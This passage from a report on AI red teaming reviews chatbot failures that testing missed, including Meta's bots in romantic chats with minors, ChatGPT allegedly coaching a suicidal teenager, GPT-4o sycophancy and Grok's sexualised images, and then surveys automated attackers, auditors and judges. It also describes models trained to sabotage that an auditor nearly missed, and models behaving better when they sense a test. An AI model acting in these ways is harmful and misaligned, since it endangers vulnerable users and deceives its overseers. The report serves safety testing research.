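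OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems of behaviour, even when the evidence is an impression instead of a score.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

Much of the evidence in the Meta case comes from a leaked document and a lawsuit. In August 2025 Reuters published details of internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the 200-page document prohibited descriptions of sexual actions to a child during role-play. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*, and later called the permission an error.

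A tester who applied those rules would have marked a chatbot's flirtation with a 13-year-old as a pass, and sending more probes would have produced the same result.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children and obtained internal messages through the case. A Reuters story, reprinted by LexisNexis as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, describes the messages that became public in January 2026. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters under 18. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters. Meta released the chatbots early that year. In March, two employees wrote to each other that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and staff were working on romance chatbots that minors could use.

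These messages show that safety staff saw the risk around the time of release. They are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing he wrote. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its own staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg asking for explicit chatbots to be kept away from younger users.

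In August 2026, a New Mexico court found Meta at fault for harming children's wellbeing and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describes a ruling about Meta's social media platforms, so the ruling does not establish that the state's claims about chatbots are true.

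The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, more than a year after the release, that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of all ages. That August, Common Sense Media (2025), a group that rates technology for families, tested Meta AI and found that it readily promoted self-harm and eating disorders. The group recommended that nobody under 18 use the product. Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers in January 2026 while it built a version with parental controls.

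This is probably a known failure, given what the safety staff wrote. The permissive rules may instead have kept testers from looking for romantic conversations with minors or from counting them as failures. Cost is not a convincing excuse for a company of Meta's size, which evidently had the money to test its competitors' chatbots. By June 2026, hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex (Constantin, 2026, *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots*).

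### Lawsuits over long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that the chatbot coached their son in how to end his life. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the chatbot had given him links to expert help as well as advice and encouragement. Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit against Character.AI allege that its chatbots encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. The company later added parental controls.

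OpenAI had described testing its models' answers about suicide before launches. If the Raines' account is right, the links to expert help suggest that the safeguards sometimes worked. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that those safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A tester who sends one message about suicide and gets a helpline number will reasonably record a pass, even if the same model would give a dangerous answer several hundred messages later. The April update can't explain this case, because Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released it.

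The most likely explanation is that testing left out very long conversations with vulnerable users. A tester might feel it improper to write as a suicidal boy for weeks, and a rule protecting testers' wellbeing might forbid it. But the cost of such a test is enough to explain why a company wouldn't run it, so the case is weak evidence that propriety or wellbeing rules narrowed the testing. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after products were released.

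There is a good argument that this failure was already known. In February 2023, the New York Times reported on its front page that Bing's chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model, could behave very differently after a long conversation. By early 2025, OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had connected the two and tested how its chatbot handled suicide in long conversations. Character.AI would find it harder to claim surprise, since its product was companionship and its users came for long, intimate conversations.

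### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

In early January 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photo of someone and have Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, post a sexualised version in the same thread. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) write in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that analyses put the peak at more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The victims included celebrities, private citizens and children.

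X offered little explanation at first. Its leadership called the reports "legacy media lies", and Musk responded to some of the evidence with laughing emojis. The company later restricted image generation for some users and claimed to have fixed the problem. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while Ofcom and the European Union opened investigations. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that xAI negligently released a product that exploits women for profit.

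Little is public about how xAI tested the feature. So many users got these images simply by asking that bad luck in testing is very unlikely to explain the failure. People have since argued over whether the law or the company's neglect explains why xAI didn't prevent the images.

Riana Pfefferkorn applied her argument about legal risk to xAI in the New York Times, writing that such companies should test their models rigorously but that the current law "frightens companies". Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her, and its author agrees that the law limits testing but doubts that xAI wanted a much safer model. He expects that xAI would consider child abuse images unacceptable but most other offensive pictures permissible, since Grok is supposed to be "unfiltered".

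Legal limits are a weak excuse for missing this failure in images of adults. A tester at xAI could have found it in minutes with a photograph of one consenting volunteer.

For images of children, the law prevents the direct test. But Grok edited photographs of adults and children through the same feature. If xAI had found that Grok would undress a consenting volunteer, it could have blocked sexualised edits of any real person's photograph. That would have protected many children without anyone creating an illegal image. xAI could also have switched off the generator and checked which requests got past its filters. Lau and colleagues call the scale of the abuse unprecedented, and xAI's American rivals worked under the same federal law. The law is therefore a poor explanation for why Grok had so few protections for children, though it can explain why xAI was unable to measure how well they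 worked.

Judging from how xAI marketed Grok and reacted to complaints, the company probably knew about the failure with adults, or would have accepted it if it had looked. The rival explanation is that xAI never tested for it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Testing before release | When the public found it | Likeliest explanation | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Red teaming of the model and the product; stress tests | Within about a week | Excluded probe: testers didn't expect long personal chats | Known failure, because of the complaint from India |
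| Gemini images, 2024 | Several internal reviews | Within three weeks | Excluded probe: reviewers looked for too little variety | Known failure, according to some employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Automated tests, expert chats, A/B test | Within three days | Known failure, in part | Excluded probe: no launch test for sycophancy |
| Meta's chatbots, 2024–25 | Little is public, but safety staff objected | After more than a year | Known failure | Excluded probe: internal rules permitted the behaviour |
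| ChatGPT and suicide, 2025 (alleged) | Questions about suicide | When the parents sued, four months after the death | Excluded probe: very long conversations cost too much | Known failure, given earlier evidence about long chats |
| Grok, adults, 2026 | Little is public | Unclear; widespread by early January | Known failure | Excluded probe: xAI never tried it |
| Grok, children, 2026 | Little is public | Unclear; widespread by early January | Excluded probe, partly because of the law | Neglect of lawful substitutes |

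The law plausibly explains a gap in testing in only one row of the table. Propriety might have contributed to several, but no message, memo or crossed-out test proves that it did. Most of the rows are explained by ordinary causes, such as a narrow idea of how people would use the product or a decision to launch anyway.

### Incidents and what the tests covered

A handful of famous cases can't show how often testers overlook problems that later occur. To measure that, someone would have to take a large set of incidents and check whether each developer had tested that kind of conversation before release. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Public databases could supply the incidents, but the record of what was tested is in companies' private test plans.

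The closest measurements compare what testers tried with how people use the systems, not with incidents, and their results differ. The red teamers in *STAR* mostly skipped requests for advice, which were common in the conversations that users had flagged. The educators who built their own chatbots tried most of the ordinary uses but few of the adversarial ones. The difference probably comes from the role each group was playing.

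The companies in the table had a focus closer to that of the red teamers. Microsoft described what it had learned about hostile users, OpenAI's safety tests were mostly about malicious ones, and Google had tuned its image feature against violence and explicit content. But in some cases they had prepared for the wrong kind of user, because people who ask for a picture of a Viking or ask ChatGPT whether to quit a job aren't attacking anything.

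Researchers could make a rough start on the missing count without private records by sorting a random sample of incidents by kind of harm and comparing them with the harms listed in the system card that the developer published at launch. This would measure what companies claim to cover, not what they tested, and it would leave out developers that publish no card. Researchers would also need to count each failure once, however many newspapers covered it, so that a scandal like Grok's didn't dominate the sample.

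### What the public record leaves out

The public sees the failures that remain after testing but seldom hears about the ones that testers caught. Suppose a chatbot has 100 serious flaws before launch. Eighty concern subjects that the red team tests, and the team finds and fixes 90 per cent of those, or 72. The other 20 concern subjects it never tests. Users will then encounter 28 flaws, and 20 of them (71 per cent) will come from the untested subjects. A journalist who studied only those 28 might conclude that the red team was useless, although it had removed nearly three-quarters of the flaws. Another company that started with only those 28 flaws, and whose red team caught none of them, would have the same public record.

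Occasionally, a failure that testers catch before release does become public, as in Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (February 2026). If Meta held the product back because of these results, its testers protected children. The story still reads as an embarrassment for Meta, which helps explain why companies don't publicize such results.

Which failures become publicly known also depends on who complains. Gupta's post about Sydney on a support forum described much the same behaviour as Roose's column, but it got no outside attention for about three months. Roose's conversation reached the front page within days. Failures that mostly affect people who have no audience, or who write in languages few journalists read, will take longer to become known, and some may never be.

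Some failures are easier to see than others. Grok posted its images in public threads, and anybody could ask Gemini for a picture of a Viking and share the result. When a chatbot slowly encourages a lonely man's delusions, the evidence is in a private chat history, which other people may read only after something terrible has happened. Failures of this kind are therefore probably more common than the list of scandals suggests.

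Rare failures are also likely to be missing from the table. Rarity isn't the most likely explanation for any of the rows, but red teams may still miss rare failures often. A reporter who hears about a bad answer will try to reproduce it, and may drop the story if the next 50 attempts produce nothing.

Companies are also selective about what they disclose afterwards. Ren and colleagues note that organisations have strong incentives to withhold red-teaming results because disclosure could damage their reputations. The explanations companies give often favour them. If a failure was impossible to find in a laboratory, as Scott suggested, nobody at Microsoft was at fault for missing it. Brin's admission that Google hadn't tested thoroughly was less favourable to the company, but an accidental gap in testing still sounds better than a decision to launch with a known problem.

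Lawsuits can force out documents that a company would never have published, as New Mexico's did. But the side that releases them chooses the ones that support its case, and a company can often settle before the rest become public. Admitting problems also exposes a company to criticism. Outsiders know that OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI admitted it, and critics promptly used the admission as evidence that the company had released the update too early. xAI disclosed so little about how it tested Grok that its critics have no comparable admission to quote.

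## What automated red teaming adds and what it inherits

Software could have sent many of the prompts that these companies' testers left out. An attacker model can ask a chatbot fifteen questions in minutes, or keep requesting pictures of historical figures from an image generator overnight. But people still decide what to test for and what counts as a failure, so an automated test can have the same gaps as a manual one.

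### The loop and its reward

Suppose the furniture shop automates its red teaming. An employee lists the harms to look for, such as false refund promises and dangerous assembly advice, and writes a few sample probes for each. An attacker model writes new probes based on the samples, and the shop's chatbot answers them. A judge model scores each answer against the shop's rules. The system saves the probes that scored well, and the attacker builds on them in the next round. After a few hundred rounds, a person reads the highest-scoring conversations and decides which are real failures.

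If the attacker earns a reward only for success, it will tend to repeat whatever worked. Designers can prevent this by rewarding novelty as well. A simple reward for a probe x is

R(x) = s(x) × (1 − m(x))

Here s(x) is the judge's score, from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a clear failure, and m(x), also from 0 to 1, is the probe's similarity to the closest earlier successful probe. Suppose refund probes usually score 0.9 and wardrobe probes 0.4. Without the second factor, the attacker does best if it keeps rewording its refund question. With it, a refund probe that is 95 per cent similar to an earlier success gets 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, while a wardrobe probe that is 20 per cent similar gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, about seven times as much.

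Under this formula, the attacker also inherits gaps in the shop's rules. If the rules don't mention emotional attachment, the judge will give a chatbot's declaration of love a score of 0, and the reward will be 0 however novel the probe was. The reward also depends on how the system measures similarity. Researchers often compare wording, but questions about returning a lamp and returning a rug may share few words and still expose the same flaw.

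By 2022, researchers were using one language model to red team another. Over the next two years they worked to make the probes more varied, for example by combining each kind of harm with several styles of attack. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, makes coverage and diversity part of the attacker's objective, because many earlier attackers were effective only within a narrow range.

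*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack works, and the defending model earns one for resisting and finishing its task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Its attacks became more varied when it trained against many defenders with different weaknesses, because it had to look for the weakness of each. Automatic checks also reject attacks that a real attacker couldn't carry out. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its recent main models.

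### People and software compared

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with 30 puzzles about the security of language models. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to make a model reveal protected information. Players who used some automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, players who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

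The players chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of requests, so persistent players were more likely to count as automated. The researchers' company, Dreadnode, runs Crucible.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with the automated attacker succeeding in 84 per cent of scenarios and human red teamers in 13 per cent. Both tried to hide instructions in material that GPT-5.1 would read during a task. The human attacks came from a competition in late 2025, and GPT-Red worked in OpenAI's own copy of the competition.

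Part of GPT-Red's lead probably came from practice. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing drafts on the target, and did much better when it could test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that such comparisons can mislead, because people who enter open competitions range from experts to beginners, and software often makes far more attempts than they do. GPT-Red clearly outperformed the average entrant, but the figures are weaker evidence of how it compares with the best.

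Neither comparison measures how wide a range of failures was found, because the organisers set the goals in advance. A Crucible player, for example, gets no credit for noticing that a model is useless to blind customers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. There is some evidence that GPT-Red covers human attacks well within its speciality. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, apart from one grading error. However, the entrants wrote those attacks for older models, and people attacking GPT-5.6 would presumably try different ones.

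An Anthropic experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing whether software can find a problem nobody has pointed out. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who also read some of the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

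The software had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. The researcher's main contribution was therefore to recognise which results mattered. The experiment involved one researcher and five models, and nobody tried the task without the software. The two harmless models also behaved unusually badly, which hid the three saboteurs. All three would have stood out from their scores alone if compared with the version of Claude then on sale.

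### Embarrassment and refusals

Automated red teaming can spare testers the embarrassment of writing material that colleagues might see, such as a widower's love letters to an AI assistant. A person still has to ask for the letters, but that is probably less awkward than writing them. In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, researchers describe a situation in ordinary language, in what the company calls a seed instruction. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools, a second model responds, and a third scores the conversation. A tester could write "a widower has grown attached to the assistant," and the first model could write the letters.

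A small study suggests that this distance helps. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 industry practitioners write personas, short descriptions of characters whose point of view the software should adopt. Ten of them based at least one persona on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when they wrote in the first person than when they wrote about someone else. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

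This is better evidence of self-censorship than most of the interviews with red teamers, because the researchers watched participants hold back. But they didn't count abandoned probes, and people may behave differently when watched. The discomfort also seems to have come from identifying with the character, which isn't quite the same as fearing a manager's opinion.

An attacker model may refuse to write hostile probes because developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues avoided this in some experiments by using an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety constraints. Outside researchers often have to use a public model with its refusals and filters in place.

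*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives an example of probes lost this way. The researchers removed 32 of Petri's 181 seed instructions, some because they didn't suit the experiment's design and others because they triggered content filters. Those were excluded probes in the strict sense, because there was a written plan and a recorded reason for dropping them.

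If an attacker model refuses to write a hostile question and nobody records the refusal, it would do more damage than a recorded one. If the attacker sends a polite question instead, the chatbot will give a harmless answer and the judge will record a pass. A team can guard against this by counting the attacker's refusals on each subject and reading a sample of its probes. The team could then assign the subjects the attacker avoids to a different model or a person.

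### The law and the people who read the results

An illegal image is still illegal when software writes the prompt, and software would also struggle to judge such images. Kale and colleagues point out that an accurate classifier for child sexual abuse material needs data from real offences, which most organisations can't access. Automation can also put outside testers at greater risk of being banned, since a company is more likely to notice an account that sends thousands of hostile messages.

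Software spares people from reading some of the material, but it can leave them with the worst of it. In the sabotage experiment, the researcher read only a fraction of the 2,100 conversations, choosing from those with the highest scores.

People may also have to look at harmful content to build the tools. A tester in China told Ren and colleagues that staff labelled such content to train automated labelling software. The tester compared the question of whether the software protects staff to "the 'chicken or the egg' dilemma". *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human testers and help them develop their skills. This matters for coverage because a company that automates all the easier tests may leave beginners with no tests to learn on.

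### Borrowed ideas of harm

An automated judge applies somebody's definition of harm, and its users don't always examine that definition. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said he had "inherited" his definition of toxicity from the paper behind the classifier he used. Another selected adversarial prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept only those whose answers a second classifier labeled harmful. His data would have left out any harm that either tool wasn't built to detect. A third did check the labels in a popular dataset, and removed 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with how they were labeled.

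Some answers are difficult for any general-purpose judge to assess. A participant pointed out that only a professional can tell whether instructions for making poison gas would work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated scoring but acknowledges that human evaluation would have been preferable and that some of its goals required specialist knowledge. The researchers also didn't specifically train or test their attacker in languages other than English.

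The judge may also share the target's blind spots. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri's judges often use the same models the tool is testing, and may inherit subtle biases such as penalising ambiguous answers too heavily. A judge that accepts the same things as the target would be worse for coverage than an overly strict one, because it would record failures as passes. A team can check for this by having people who know the subject review a sample of passes as well as failures.

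Personas are meant to give the attacker some of the variety of a mixed team. Deng and colleagues took up to 150 published harmful requests and had GPT-4o rewrite them from a character's point of view. They sent the rewritten prompts to six models and separately measured how often the prompts drew an unsafe answer and how little their wording overlapped.

| How the software rewrote the requests | Success rate | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
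|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| As one fixed character, a historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| As expert red teamers invented by the software | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| As ordinary users invented by the software | 16.0% | 0.670 |

A team that chose a persona by success rate alone would pick the historical revisionist, whose prompts were slightly more alike than those written without a persona. The ordinary-user personas produced the most varied wording but barely improved the success rate. All the prompts started from the same published requests, so the personas changed the phrasing of requests about known harms and had little chance to add new harms. GPT-4o, one of the six targets, also judged the answers, including its own.

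Deng and colleagues accept that personas can be stereotyped and don't capture the full range of human experience. A persona might well have exposed the shop's bad wardrobe advice, because a current model can probably recognize that a drawing is no use to a blind customer. The model is less likely to recognize an insult that people use in one region and seldom write down.

### Simulating long conversations

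Automation may have its clearest coverage advantage in long conversations, which human testers often skip because they take so much time. Petri's auditor can keep up a conversation over many turns, then go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. Its first release tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and covered harms including flattery and encouraging a user's delusions.

These conversations are still short compared with some real ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* allowed the auditor 30 turns, far more than Anthropic's early crowdworkers usually managed but far fewer than the hundreds of messages a distressed teenager might send. GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks than on single-turn ones. Longer simulations are possible but cost more. They can show what a chatbot says to a distressed user, but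 a simulated user doesn't actually become lonelier or more deluded, so researchers would have to study real people to learn how the chatbot affects them.

The model under test may also notice that the user isn't real and behave better than it would with a customer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce this with more realistic scenarios and a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47.3 per cent. The changes also made some planted temptations so subtle that models missed them. Dish, an add-on Anthropic introduced with Petri's third version, runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

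Different tools can give very different results for the same model. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a rival to Petri, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under ANCHOR. ANCHOR uses a specially trained auditor and lets the target take real actions in a live environment, whereas Petri simulated them. ANCHOR's developers have an interest in making it look good, but a gap this large means that a low score from one tool is weak evidence of safety.

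Extra information doesn't reliably help an automated auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave Petri's auditor a codebase or records of the target's past behaviour. With the codebase, the auditor sometimes drew out less bad behaviour, and the records brought no convincing benefit.

Petri's scores also depend on its seed instructions, which describe the scenarios to test. Anthropic warns that the absolute numbers mean little because they reflect how many seed instructions could provoke each behaviour, and *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) adds that the auditor's ability limits what it finds. But anyone can read the seed instructions, which is rarely true of a company's test plan, and an outsider who notices a missing subject can propose an instruction to cover it. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make it independent of any AI developer.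 Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 seed instructions.

### Starting from what users write

A team may find probes in users' messages that it couldn't think of itself. Four of the researchers in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* built datasets from conversations between people and models. One had seen members of an online forum discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and his team sorted their attempts into six kinds of risk. Another team chose 22 categories before its sessions began. Fixed categories make results easier to compare, but a team using them can miss a harm nobody expected. Sorting the conversations afterwards can reveal that harm, but the results depend more on who does the sorting.

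The furniture shop could use software to sort a month of customers' messages by subject and language, then compare the results with its test log. This would show that a tenth of the messages were in Polish and that none of the tests were. An attacker model could write variations on the real Polish messages, and a Polish speaker could check a sample of the judge model's decisions. OpenAI's replay of past ChatGPT conversations also draws on real users' messages.

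The evidence that users raise different subjects is stronger than the evidence that testing those subjects uncovers many new failures. *STAR* found this difference in requests for advice but did not test what advice-based probes would find. A new product also has no users to learn from before it launches. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, too many for people to read, so teams that collect messages on this scale also need automated judges.

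A tester at a company in China told Ren and colleagues that the company had recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional red teamers. These users may know tricks that staff don't, but they are a poor source of probes about the problems ordinary customers have.

### Why practitioners held back

Of the 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated help but did not rely on existing tools. They described the tools as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thought because "robots lack the emotional capacity to understand it".

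Participants were open to using AI. One tester needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to attack a system, and found that ChatGPT could turn a single false story into many versions. His whole team adopted the method. Another participant wanted tools that adapt to different fields, with human experts supplying the first examples and principles.

Newer models have made the complaint about performance outdated, at least for attacks like those GPT-Red specialises in, but the complaint about fit still partly holds. Petri accepts instructions in ordinary language, so an expert in child safety or medicine can supply a scenario without writing code. The practitioners who tried Deng and colleagues' tool were surprised by prompts they would not have thought of and could see ways to use it at work, though its makers ran the session. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so testers elsewhere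 cannot use it.

The complaint about accuracy is still partly valid. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, the software judged individual conversations well, but deleting a company's data is easier to recognise as harmful than a slightly cruel reply to a lonely user. Ren and colleagues published their interviews in November 2025, and only new interviews would show whether testers now trust software to judge such subtle cases.
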